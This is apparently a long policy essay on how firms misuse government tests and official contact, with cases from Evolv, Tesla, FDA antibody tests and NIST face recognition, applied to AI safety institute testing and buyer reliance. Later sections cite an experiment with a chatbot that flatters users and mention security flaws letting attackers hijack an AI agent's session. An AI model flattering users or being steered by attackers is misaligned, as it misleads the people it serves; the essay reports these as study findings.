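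Readers also could not work out the knife score from the public version, which IPVM found had merged eight separate weapons assessments into one average of 2.7. If one of the eight was 1.3, the other seven must have averaged 2.9, so the bad result lowered the average by only about 0.2. The overall score diluted it further by including full marks for features such as an icon that shows when the scanner has lost its connection.

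Evolv's employees used tracked changes to delete passages from drafts, including the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". NCS4 replied that it used tracked changes only to collect feedback, that it did not alter individual ratings, and that evaluators approved any changes to their comments. Evolv said that every company pays to take part and that serious customers could read the private report. It also argued that publishing the details would show attackers how to beat the scanner.

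That is a good reason not to publish which knives get through, but a weaker one for publishing a high overall score with no warning about knives. Although such a warning might have given an attacker some information, a school about to replace its metal detectors needed it more.

NCS4 also said that its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities" and that it endorses no products. Evolv had again claimed validation where the tester said there was none. But NCS4 had made the claim easier to make, because its staff told Evolv during planning that the exercise was "a great time to showcase" features from the company's sales demonstrations, and the two organisations coordinated their publicity.

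Evolv could quote an official disclaimer accurately when doing so helped the company. In the same month as the NPSA claim, Evolv (2024) announced that the SEC was investigating it and included the SEC's guidance that an investigation does not indicate that the law was broken.

### What followed for Evolv

In October 2022 a student carried a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner at a school and stabbed another student. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising in the US, cited the attack when it took action against Evolv in November 2024. It alleged that the company had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, and more accurately than metal detectors. The agency's announcement does not mention the British claim, but the settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting "testing, or the results of any testing".

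The settlement, which a court approved that December, required no payment from Evolv but let some schools cancel their contracts. In its annual report of March 2026, Evolv wrote that 65 customers had been offered the chance to cancel and five had accepted. The others may have been satisfied, or may have had no replacement ready. Evolv's revenue rose by 40% in 2025, to $146 million. The company said the FTC's inquiry was about "past marketing language" and not how well the scanner worked, although several of the disputed claims were about the scanner's performance.

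The Justice Department ended a separate inquiry related to Evolv's accounts in August 2025. The SEC was still investigating the company's marketing when Evolv filed its annual report. Also in August 2025, Evolv agreed in principle to pay investors $15 million over claims that it had misled them about its product, testing, contracts and accounting. It expected its insurers to cover $14 million. Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the investors asked a court to approve the deal. The settlement doesn't show how much of the investors' loss, if any, came from the statements about testing.

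Evolv still has one undisputed official distinction, the Department of Homeland Security's designation of its scanner as a "Qualified Anti-Terrorism Technology". In June 2026, Evolv announced the same designation for its bag scanner (SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026)). Unlike anything NPSA or NCS4 gave the company, this is a formal decision. But its main legal effect is to limit the seller's liability after a terrorist attack, which is of little use to a school worried about pupils carrying knives.

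### Tesla and the 40% figure

Evolv credited a government body with a test that the body had not done, whereas Tesla quoted a sentence that a government body had published.

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated and closed the case the following January without identifying a defect. The agency warned in its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), that closing the case "does not constitute a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists".

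The report also briefly compared crash rates before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane, and found that the rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted the report's sentence about the drop on Twitter the same day, according to The Robot Report. Bloomberg's headline was "Tesla's Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes". Insurance Journal's *Study Questions Safety Claims About Tesla Autopilot’s Steering Feature* (2019) later reported that the figure had drawn wide attention as an apparent government validation.

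Musk's quotation was exact, but it left out a footnote stating that the rates covered all the miles the cars had driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was in use. In March 2018, after another fatal crash, Tesla turned the comparison into a causal claim, writing that the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40%. That May, NHTSA said publicly that it had not assessed the technology's effectiveness or checked whether Autosteer was on when the cars crashed.

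By then a small research company was trying to check the figure. It asked for the data in February 2017, received nothing, and sued in June. In July the agency refused the request, saying that publication would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The court ruled against the agency, and the company received the data 641 days after requesting it. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) describes the data.

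Tesla had supplied the data, which covered 43,781 cars. The agency had counted crashes in which an airbag opened and divided them by the miles driven:

- before Autosteer, 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles, or 1.33 per million miles;
- after Autosteer, 192 crashes in 235.9 million miles, or 0.81 per million miles.

That is a fall of 39%, so the arithmetic was right, but the mileage data were incomplete. For many cars, nobody had recorded the mileage at which Tesla installed Autosteer. If the last reading before installation was 2,000 miles and the first afterwards was 6,000, the agency left out the 4,000 miles in between but still counted the car's crashes. Dividing those crashes by too few miles made driving look more dangerous than it was.

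Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the missing miles were overwhelmingly in cars with the fewest recorded miles before Autosteer was installed, so the error mostly raised the "before" rate. If the missing miles had been spread evenly, both rates would have been too high by the same proportion, and the comparison might still have been valid. About 41 million uncounted miles before installation, with none uncounted afterwards, would be enough to eliminate the difference between the two rates.

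Only 5,714 cars, 13% of the total, had complete records. Among these cars, the crash rate rose 59% after installation, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles.

Although this is good evidence that the agency's figure was unreliable, it is weak evidence that Autosteer made driving more dangerous, because the cars with complete records may not have been typical. One of the company's calculations also produced the strange result that cars became less likely to have had a crash the further they had been driven, and the company reported the rise with the proviso "if these data are to be believed". It also cited insurance research that had found 13% fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

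NHTSA responded that it was reviewing the study "with interest". Its warning about what closing the case meant proved relevant in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars after a later investigation by the agency. The recall was meant to strengthen the way Autopilot checks that drivers are paying attention.

The agency deserves much of the blame for the 40% claim. It published a striking number without the crash counts or mileage behind it, put the main limitation in a footnote, and then resisted releasing the data. Tesla added the claim about cause, but a reader who checked the official report would have found a sentence that seemed to support Tesla.

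### Antibody tests sold without review

In the spring of 2020, the FDA had a problem with dozens of companies selling antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection in the blood. On 16 March, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the agency announced that it did not intend to object if companies sold these tests without its authorisation. The companies had to check the tests' accuracy themselves, notify the agency, and state on the label that the FDA had not reviewed the test.

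This was close to a no-action letter addressed to a whole industry. Within weeks, more than a hundred tests were on sale. Some were inaccurate, and some sellers claimed that the FDA had approved or authorised their tests, even though the label was supposed to say the opposite. The FDA had also published a list of companies that had notified it, which a clinic looking for a supplier could easily have mistaken for a list of acceptable products.

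Even a fairly accurate test could mislead people when few of them had been infected. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have had the virus, and a test detects 90% of them but also gives a false positive to 5% of everyone else. It will correctly identify 45 people and wrongly identify about 48, so more than half of those who think a positive result means they have some immunity will be mistaken. With a worse test the proportion would be higher, and an official endorsement, real or invented, would give people less reason to doubt the result.

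On 4 May the FDA reversed the policy. It now required commercial manufacturers to apply for emergency authorisation within ten business days and meet minimum standards of accuracy. Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the officials responsible for medical devices and diagnostic tests, gave the agency's account in *The FDA's Experience with Covid-19 Antibody Tests* (2021). They had considered the risk acceptable partly because the tests were not meant to diagnose a current infection. They wrote that, given what they had since learned, they would not have let companies sell the tests without review, even under the original conditions.

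Officials rarely admit a mistake so plainly, which makes their account more credible than a defence of the policy would have been. Their experience also suggests that disclaimers are unreliable when companies have to apply them to their own products. The sellers who ignored the labelling rule were probably the ones whose customers most needed the warning.

### Face recognition and the NIST scores

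NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, has tested face-recognition software for many years. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST publishes the error rates. It doesn't set a pass mark or certify the algorithms, but its tables make it easy to see who came first, and vendors advertise where they placed.

Such an advertisement can be true and still be of little use to a buyer. NIST runs separate tests for different kinds of photograph, such as visa pictures and police mugshots, and for different tasks, such as comparing two faces or searching for one face among millions. Several companies can therefore truthfully claim a first place. NIST tests the algorithm a company submits, not the cameras, lighting and settings that a shop or police force will use. A low average error rate can also hide differences between groups. In a 2019 study of 189 algorithms, NIST found that many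 were 10 to 100 times more likely to mistake two Asian or African American people for the same person than two white people.

IntelliVision, an American company that sells face-recognition software for uses such as home security, advertised that its software was among the most accurate on the market and had no racial or gender bias. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for either claim. The FTC's complaint compared the advertising with NIST's test results, in which IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the hundred best and their error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. The company settled without a court ruling on the allegations, and agreed not to make such claims without competent testing to support them.

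A government test result is much harder to exaggerate when anyone can read it. NIST's scores worked against the company here because they were public, so the FTC or a customer could look them up. Checking the Tesla figure took a lawsuit, and Evolv's knife-detection score came out through a public records request.

### How AI developers describe government tests

Governments don't publish most of their test results on AI models in this way, so outsiders depend heavily on how developers word their system cards and launch posts. Some of these accounts are accurate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 prints AISI's reservations directly below AISI's finding, though it doesn't include one limitation that AISI explained later.

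OpenAI published a different kind of accurate account in September 2025, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. It reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites and software on a person's behalf. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. Naming the flaws gives readers information they can use, although the post also served OpenAI's interests by showing how quickly it responded.

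In its November 2025 post announcing Gemini 3, Google called the model its most secure yet and said it had given early access to bodies such as AISI, but did not say what AISI had tested or found. Readers will probably assume that the result was good, since Google mentions the access in a passage about the model's safety. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic likewise describes its nuclear partnership but withholds the results.

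Neither omission is evidence of misuse. Results on nuclear weapons may be too dangerous to publish, and AISI does not publish everything it finds. A developer may also have to finish its launch post before the testers finish their report. But Google could have said, without compromising anyone's security, that early access does not mean approval.

When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it described the government's role more modestly than the press did, which referred to approved customers. Perhaps the company disliked the arrangement and did not want to advertise it.

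None of these statements is misleading in the way that Evolv's was. A developer would mislead readers if, for example, it presented a test for one danger as a judgement on the whole model, or claimed a result for a version that the testers never saw. But four or five prominent documents cannot show how often that happens. Developers have good reason to write system cards carefully, because lawyers and safety researchers read them closely, while fewer critics hear what a salesperson tells a hospital.

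### Three ways for a claim to go wrong

False claims, such as Evolv's about NPSA or an antibody seller's about FDA approval, are the easiest to deal with. A journalist or customer can ask the official body whether it did what the company says, and a regulator can act against the company without testing the product. But asking doesn't work if the official body won't answer. If the Home Office had given the BBC a plain reply in 2022, Evolv might not have repeated its claim in 2024.

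A true claim that leaves out its limits is harder to catch than a false one, because the official body will confirm it. NCS4 did give Evolv 2.84 out of 3, but people needed the knife score in the private report to tell whether that number was misleading. A buyer who asks a company whether a government tested its product therefore also has to ask for the tester's own words, the version tested and the worst result, and rely less on the test if the company refuses.

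Checking a claim with the official body can make things worse when that body encouraged the claim. The researchers who doubted the 40% figure had to sue the agency that published it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had a milder version of this problem after giving Payactiv an "approval order". In such cases the company may be repeating official language in good faith, and punishing it would leave the official statement uncorrected. The official body has to correct its own statement, as the FDA did after seven weeks, and has to do so while people are still using the product.

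## Do buyers and investors take official contact for approval, and do disclaimers help?

Evolv and the sellers of antibody tests evidently expected an official name to help sales, and research suggests it often does. In one study, young financial companies raised more money after a regulator admitted them to a trial scheme, although another study of the same scheme found no such gain. Most doctors in an American survey overestimated what an official label on new drugs meant. Notices that merely deny approval have done little to correct such beliefs, while explanations of what the evidence lacks have done somewhat better. There seems to be no published experiment on how buyers interpret an AI safety institute's tests.

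### Funding in the British sandbox

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, set up the world's first regulatory sandbox in 2015. It accepted 118 of 375 applicants, in five groups, between November 2016 and April 2019. Each company had a case officer to explain the rules and six months to try its product on a limited number of customers.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, followed 56 of these companies, leaving out large firms and those with poor records. They estimated that entering increased the capital a company raised over the next two years by about 15%, or about $700,000 at the size of the average deal. Its chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about 3 percentage points, compared with an average of 6%.

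It is hard to know what a company would have raised without entering the sandbox, so Cornelli and colleagues compared companies that had entered with companies that the FCA admitted later. A company's funding could rise after entry because of a general boom in financial technology, and entrants could raise more than companies outside the sandbox because the FCA is good at picking promising ones.

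Suppose company A enters the sandbox in June 2017 and company B in July 2018. Over the year in between, A's annual funding rises from $1 million to $1.5 million and B's from $1 million to $1.2 million. B has not entered yet, so its $200,000 increase must have another cause, such as a boom, and A would probably have gained about as much without the sandbox. The other $300,000 of A's increase is the estimated effect of entry. The study combined many such comparisons over 22 quarters.

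The method works only if A and B would have grown similarly without the sandbox. Earlier and later entrants showed no sign of diverging beforehand, and the groups were mostly similar in age, location and whether they had revenue. But a company might have entered just as its product was improving, or delayed asking investors for money until the FCA had accepted it. Either would make the sandbox look more effective than it was. A comparison with 158 similar companies that never entered gave almost the same estimate, 15.1%, but it can't rule out those possibilities either.

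The 15% figure is less reliable than it looks. Companies raised nothing in 94% of the quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added 1 to every amount before taking logs. Percentages calculated that way depend on whether the amounts are in dollars, thousands or millions. The figure also fits poorly with the rise in the chance of raising money. A company that raises money 50% more often, in deals of the usual size, should raise about 50% more capital. Models that handle the zeros differently also showed an increase, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

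Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five groups and reached a different conclusion. They compared 38 sandbox companies with 38 others from the same industries and founding years. The sandbox companies raised money in 17.4% of quarters and the others in 12.8%. But the sandbox companies raised money no more often after entering (16.2% of quarters) than before (19.6%). This evidence suggests that the FCA picked companies investors already liked, and that admission did not help them raise money more often.

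With so few companies, Hellmann and colleagues could have missed a real gain. After adjusting for other factors, they estimated a fall of 1.4 percentage points after entry, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. That range includes a gain of 3 points but excludes a 50% increase, which would be more than 3 points in their sample because its companies raised money more often to begin with. The two teams' models also differed. Cornelli and colleagues compared each company with its own earlier record and let the effect of entry vary with the company's age, location and chief executive's sex. Hellmann and colleagues did neither in their main analysis.

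### Why admission might attract money

If admission did help companies raise money, investors may have taken it as an endorsement. But FCA supervision may also have given investors better information about companies they barely knew, and a case officer's advice may have made a company less likely to break the law.

Cornelli and colleagues think better information for investors and lower legal costs best explain the rise in funding. The gains were largest for young and small companies, about which investors know least. Entry raised funding by 4.3% from foreign investors and 3.2% from British ones, and by 4.1% from first-time investors and 2.5% from existing ones. Legal advice seems to have mattered too, because the gain was only about half as large when the chief executive already had a background in law or finance.

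However, an endorsement effect would produce much the same pattern. Foreign investors who have never dealt with a company are also the most likely to rely on a regulator's reputation. Cornelli and colleagues accept that selection could have worked as "a stamp of approval". They add that admission may instead have increased companies' need for money, since a company that can start selling has to pay for sales staff.

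The timing gives some support to the endorsement explanation. Funding rose slightly in the quarter before entry and was already higher in the first quarter after it, too early for a six-month trial to have produced many results for investors to study. The researchers suggest that some companies already knew they had been accepted and may have told investors about their "still-informal relationship with the FCA". If that guess is right, some investors were responding to official contact before the trial began. Lower legal risk could also explain an early rise, because companies needed authorisation before they could start testing.

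Investors who took admission as a good sign may have been right. The FCA rejected more than two-thirds of applicants and looked for genuine innovations that would benefit consumers. About 75% of the sandbox companies were still operating in 2022, compared with 60% of similar companies outside, although the extra funding may have kept some of them in business. Investors would have been wrong to treat admission as a finding that the product was safe for customers. The study did not measure what investors believed, or whether they lost money by trusting the regulator's name.

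An investor has less reason to be impressed by an AISI test, because AISI chooses which models to test by how dangerous they might be, not by how good they are.

### An official word on a drug

Funding data show how investors acted, but in experiments on drug labels, researchers asked people what they believed. Since 2012, the FDA has been able to designate a drug as a "breakthrough" if it treats a serious condition and preliminary evidence suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatments. The designation speeds up development and review, but it doesn't mean anyone has shown the drug to be better.

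In 2015 Krishnamurti, Woloshin and colleagues tested the word "breakthrough" on 597 American adults with an average age of 36 (AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* (2015)). Everyone read a short description of the same lung cancer drug, which the FDA had approved because it shrank tumours. One group read only the facts, including that the drug met the criteria for a breakthrough. A second group read the same facts with the word "breakthrough" added, and a third read them with "promising" added.

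The words added no facts, but they roughly doubled the share of people who thought the drug very or completely effective, from 11% to 23% and 25%. The share who thought the evidence strong rose from 43% to 59% and 63%. When the researchers offered a choice between a drug called a "breakthrough" and one that met the breakthrough criteria, 92% chose the first (Medical Xpress' *Word 'breakthrough' dramatically affects perceptions of a new drug's effectiveness* (2015)).

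Doctors did little better in a national survey by Kesselheim and colleagues, described by Deak (2016) in *What do doctors know about FDA drug approval standards*. The team contacted 1,148 American internists and specialists, and 692 replied. More than 75% wrongly believed the designation meant there was high-quality evidence that the drug worked better than approved treatments.

94% of the doctors preferred an "FDA-designated breakthrough drug" to one with promising early results that had not been shown to improve survival or symptoms. The second description also fits a breakthrough drug, but the comparison was a little unfair because it stated the limits of only one drug. Similarly, a developer that explains what a government test left out may look worse than a competitor that mentions only the test.

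Pharmacists seem to have understood the designation better. For *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, Herink, Johnston and colleagues (2022) surveyed 226 pharmacists in advanced clinical practice, and 78% answered at least two of three questions about the designation correctly. Only 24% called themselves familiar with it, so some may have guessed correctly. The surveys of doctors and pharmacists were not identical, so they don't establish that pharmacists know more. But people who know about drugs evidently don't always know what a regulator's labels mean, and software buyers may likewise know a lot about AI without knowing much about AISI.

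Professionals also leave out the limits of an approval when they pass information on. Fewer than half of the physicians in *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* reported telling patients when the FDA had approved a drug on an indirect measure, such as tumour shrinkage. At least a third did not consider this relevant. A patient may therefore hear a drug described as an approved breakthrough by someone who knows, or could easily find out, that nobody has yet shown it to prolong life.

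### Notices that deny approval

American law lets companies sell dietary supplements without first proving to the FDA that they work. Most supplements carry a small-print notice that the FDA has not evaluated the claims on the label. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* describes a review of 11 studies of how consumers respond to these notices. Many people did not notice the disclaimer or reported that it made no difference to them. In randomised tests, seeing the notice made little difference to what people thought of the product. Many still believed that the FDA had evaluated the product after reading the notice.

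In the largest survey in the review, which covered 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users wrongly believed that a government agency must approve products such as appetite suppressants for effectiveness before they go on sale. People who are sure that the government checks every product on the shelf can easily dismiss a one-sentence disclaimer as a formality. MM+M, a trade publication covering medical marketing, reported that many consumers did regard the disclaimer as "a mandatory statement of liability protection".

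Buyers could likewise disregard AISI's refusal to give any warranty. A buyer who has read hundreds of software contracts will have seen similar wording in most of them, usually from companies whose products worked well.

The position of a notice may matter too. In *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025) showed each of 2,239 American adults one of four labels for the same fish oil. One label said on the front that the product "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease", and on the back, in smaller type, that the research was "supportive, but not conclusive". Of the people who saw it, 60.3% thought the oil would probably help prevent a heart attack, compared with 53.9% of those whose label made no health claim. Large trials have found that fish oil does not prevent heart attacks.

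The small print did not cancel the effect of the claim on the front, though it may have weakened it. To test that, the researchers would have needed a label with the same claim and no small print, or one with the qualification on the front. Even so, the result suggests that a headline saying "tested by the government" could mislead readers if the limits appear on another page.

In *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, Green and Armstrong (2012) found no evidence that consumers benefit from government-required disclaimers in advertisements, and argued that telling people to avoid something often has the opposite effect. The supplement studies support their view on notices that deny approval, but other experiments suggest that more informative wording can help.

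### Notices that explain the evidence

Krishnamurti's team gave two more groups an explanation along with the description of the lung cancer drug. One group read the wording that the FDA requires on labels for professionals, under which continued approval "may be contingent" on further proof of benefit. The other group read "is contingent" instead. Of the people who saw "breakthrough" without an explanation, 31% wrongly believed that the drug had been proven to save lives, compared with 16% of those who read "may be contingent" and 10% of those who read "is contingent".

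Each group had only about 120 people, so the difference between "may be" and "is" could be due to chance, but the effect of explaining is too large to dismiss easily. The explanations probably worked better than the supplement notice because they included information about the drug, while the notice gives no clue about whether the product works. A reader who learns that the FDA still wants proof of benefit can work out that nobody has proved the drug saves lives.

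The FDA tested a much wider range of wording on food and supplement labels. American companies may claim that a food reduces the risk of a disease even when the evidence is weak, if they describe how weak it is. In the FDA's *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims*, 7,440 people each saw one of 124 versions of a label. Some versions described the evidence in words, and others graded it from A (strongest) to D (weakest). The table shows by how many points these disclaimers changed people's ratings of foods, compared with the same claim without a disclaimer. People rated the evidence on a five-point scale.

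| Strength of evidence | Rated strength, with words | Rated strength, with a grade | Expected benefit, with words | Expected benefit, with a grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.83 | no clear change | no clear change | +0.92 |
| C | −1.35 | −1.22 | no clear change | +0.54 |
| D, one claim | −1.60 | −2.22 | −0.89 | no clear change |
| D, another claim | −2.59 | −2.58 | −0.98 | −0.47 |

Disclaimers in words made people rate the evidence lower, as the FDA intended, but lowered their expectations of the food's benefit only when the evidence was weakest. Letter grades could backfire, because people who saw a C thought the evidence was weaker than people who saw no disclaimer did, yet thought the food was more likely to prevent the disease. Perhaps people took any grade as a sign that an official had examined the product, and took a C as a pass, as it is at most schools.

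The results were worse for dietary supplements. Words clearly lowered the rating of the evidence for only one of the four weaker claims, and a B grade raised the rating by half a point. With about 60 people per label and dozens of comparisons, some of the smaller effects are probably due to chance, though this is much less likely for the 0.92 increase from a B grade on foods.

Grades did help in one way, as people who saw a C or D on a food were 0.5 to 0.8 points less inclined to think it would prevent diseases the label did not mention. Buyers of AI products need to avoid the same mistake of assuming that a model that did well in a test of one danger is also safe in other ways. But none of these experiments used a notice that listed what an official body had not examined, which is the kind an AI safety institute would most need.

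### Labels on AI systems

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested specific warnings on a chatbot in an experiment with 2,610 people. Participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI that tended to flatter them. One group saw no label, a second saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, a third saw a warning that the AI was sycophantic, and a fourth saw that warning with a description of the effects sycophancy could have.

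The bare notice made no detectable difference. Both specific warnings lowered people's trust in the AI's moral judgement, but only slightly, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. An effect of 0.18 means that about 57% of people who saw no label would trust the AI more than the average person who saw the warning, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The warnings had even less effect on how far people followed the AI's advice, which suggests that a label can change people's stated opinion of a product without much changing how they use it.

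That experiment concerned warnings about a fault, whereas a government test is more often a reason for confidence. Research on favourable labels is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of software that gives investment advice, reviews earlier work in which certification labels sometimes had no effect on trust. One study it covers found that labels increase trust in a product that people distrust, but that beyond some point a further label adds nothing. If this holds for AI, a government test would increase trust in an unknown developer more than in a famous one.

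Who tests a system may also matter. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), responsible authorities and personal experience of a system seemed to be the two biggest reasons for trusting AI. Many interviewees liked the idea of a central body producing the labels. These answers suggest that people might trust a government institute's name more than a private auditor's, but a few people's opinions about imaginary labels are weak evidence of how they would treat a real one.

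There is little evidence about business buyers beyond commentary. The business magazine Raconteur advised them to do their own checks rather than defer to AISI, because the institute does not assess how a model will perform in a particular organisation. But the article also says that AISI can provide a "trusted vendor" stamp and may filter "truly bad" models out of the market, and AISI does neither. If these mistakes appear even in an article that warns against relying too much on AISI, its readers probably make them too.

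### An experiment on government testing

A direct test would show software buyers from hospitals, schools and banks a brochure for the same product, such as an assistant that summarises patients' records. Each buyer would be randomly assigned one of four versions of the brochure.

| Version | What the brochure says about testing | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | Nothing | The starting point |
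| Bare mention | AISI tested the model before release | Against no mention, the effect of official contact alone |
| Scope statement | The same, plus the version tested, how long the test took, what it covered and left out, and that AISI does not approve models | Against the bare mention, whether stating the limits corrects mistaken beliefs |
| Failure disclosed | The same as the scope statement, plus one failure that the testers found | Against the scope statement, whether bad news does more than a list of limits |

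The buyers would then say whether the government had approved the product, could have stopped its sale, had tested the version now on offer, and had checked whether the summaries were accurate. The correct answer to each question would be no. A higher share of wrong answers among people who saw the bare mention would directly measure implied endorsement.

A clean test justifies a little more confidence about the danger AISI tested, so higher trust alone would not prove that anyone had misread the brochure. The researchers should ask about both that danger and unrelated ones. Buyers would be reading too much into a sabotage test if it made them more confident that the assistant would copy drug doses correctly. Assadourian and colleagues also asked about unrelated benefits, namely whether fish oil prevented cancer and osteoporosis, which none of the labels mentioned.

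Asking buyers what they believe is not enough, given how little the warnings about flattery changed people's behaviour. Each buyer could also have a budget, say £10,000, to spend on their own checks before buying or keep for other purposes. If people who saw the bare mention spent less on checks for dangers that AISI had not tested, the misunderstanding would be affecting their decisions.

The experiment would be affordable with members of the public but harder to run with professional buyers. Assadourian and colleagues calculated that they needed 388 people per label, or 1,552 for four labels, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points. By the same reasoning, about 170 buyers per version, or 680 in all, would be enough to detect a rise from 40% to 55% in the share who believed the government had approved the product. A smaller study could easily miss an important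 effect.

The failure described in the fourth version may make buyers trust the product less, or trust the developer more for admitting it. A quick repair, like OpenAI's after CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, could also change how they react. Half of the group that reads this version should therefore be told that the developer has fixed the fault, and half that it has not.

People in an experiment also read more carefully than people facing a contract deadline, so the scope statement would probably work better in the study than in a real brochure. To account for this, some participants should have to follow a link to find it. Even on the front page, the statement is unlikely to correct everyone. In the drug trial, one in ten people who read the firmer explanation still believed that the drug had been proven to save lives.

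## Does informal feedback make developers and buyers less careful?

Feedback that makes products safer can still leave users worse off if developers or buyers take less care once they hear about it. In laboratory experiments, people check less when they can see what an earlier checker found. The best-known financial scandals are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show investors relying on a regulator's name but seldom show that those investors would otherwise have checked more. Nobody seems to have measured either reliance or reduced checking for AI.

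Informal feedback could do harm in four ways. Developers may test less because they expect officials to find the faults, and buyers may check less because they believe officials have already looked. Only these two effects, in which people take less care, are moral hazard. Weak companies may also seek official contact more eagerly than good ones, because they have more need of the regulator's reputation. Economists call this adverse selection, and it makes association with a regulator a poor guide to quality even though nobody has become less careful. Finally, an agency that has said something favourable may hesitate to take it back.

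### When feedback does more harm than good

Suppose 10 in every 100 new models have a serious flaw, and buyers' checks catch half of the flawed models in time. The other five cause harm. A government body then starts testing the models and finds 60% of the flaws, and developers fix every flaw it finds. That leaves four flawed models. Careful buyers catch two of them, so two cause harm instead of five. The table shows what happens if developers and buyers become less careful. All the numbers are invented.

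| Situation | Models that start out flawed | Still flawed after feedback | Models that cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Feedback, and nobody relaxes | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Feedback, and developers relax | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| Feedback, and buyers stop checking | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Feedback, developers relax and buyers stop checking | 15% | 6% | 6% |

In the bottom row, feedback has made matters worse, even though the testers found most of the flaws. Either kind of carelessness alone would have offset only part of the benefit, but their effects multiply, and together they outweigh it.

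To state this generally, let *f*₀ be the share of models that start out flawed without feedback and *f*₁ the share with it. Let *b*₀ and *b*₁ be the shares of flawed models that buyers catch without and with feedback, and *d* the share of flaws that feedback finds and developers fix. Harm is *f*₀(1 − *b*₀) without feedback and *f*₁(1 − *d*)(1 − *b*₁) with it. Feedback therefore reduces harm only if

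(*f*₁/*f*₀) × (1 − *b*₁)/(1 − *b*₀) < 1/(1 − *d*).

The left side is the factor by which carelessness multiplies harm, and the right side is the largest increase that feedback can offset. When *d* is 60%, that limit is 2.5. Buyers who stop checking double the harm and developers who relax multiply it by 1.5, so together they triple it, which exceeds the limit. If buyers still caught a quarter of the flawed models, the harm would be multiplied by only 2.25, and feedback would slightly reduce harm overall. If both groups relaxed as much as in the bottom row, testers would have to find more than two-thirds of the flaws for feedback to reduce harm.

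The example makes government testing of AI look too effective in one respect, because it assumes that the testers look for every kind of serious flaw. Suppose they look for only half of the kinds, and these account for half of the flawed models. If the testers find 60% of that half, seven models in 100 are still flawed. If buyers then stop checking altogether, 7% of models cause harm, which is worse than no feedback even though developers are as careful as before. If buyers stop checking only for the dangers that the testers covered, 4.5% of models cause harm, which is slightly better than no feedback. So cutting back on checks is much less dangerous when buyers know what the test covered.

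It also matters whether buyers and testers find the same flaws. The table is based on the assumption that buyers catch half of the flaws testers miss. But if buyers can spot only obvious flaws, and the testers have already found all of those, four models cause harm whether or not the buyers check. Buyers might instead find exactly the flaws that testers miss. Harm could then fall to zero if they kept checking, and would be 4% if they stopped. A hospital that tries a model on its own patients' records is probably closer to this second case, since AISI never sees those records.

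Feedback can't make buyers much less careful if they already check very little. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites figures showing that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they run for accuracy, drift and misuse, and only 9% of small firms do. If buyers caught only one flawed model in ten, 9% of models would cause harm without feedback. With feedback, 4% would, even if buyers stopped checking entirely. The monitoring figures cover what organisations do after purchase, not the checks they make before it, and some may monitor so little because they think someone else has checked. Still, moral hazard is probably a bigger danger among banks and hospitals with serious review teams than among small firms that never had one.

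None of the five numbers is known for AI. The best evidence concerns *d*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that tests by AISI and CAISI found safety issues that developers then addressed before release, so feedback finds some flaws. But we can't tell from the flaws testers found how many they missed. On *f*₁, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found only limited evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

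### Checking after someone else has checked

Buyers are in much the same position as the second of two people who inspect the same thing in turn, such as two radiologists reading one mammogram. If each independently finds 70% of faults, together they should find 91%. In practice, the second person may put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) measured that effort directly. Participants searched images for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. Each of the two experiments had about 20 people working alone and 40 in pairs. The second inspectors showed no sign of loafing when they could not see the first inspectors' marks. When they could see the marks, they searched for significantly less time than the first inspectors but found about as many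 targets, and the pairs still found more than people working alone. In terms of the worked example, some care was lost, but the extra check was still worth having.

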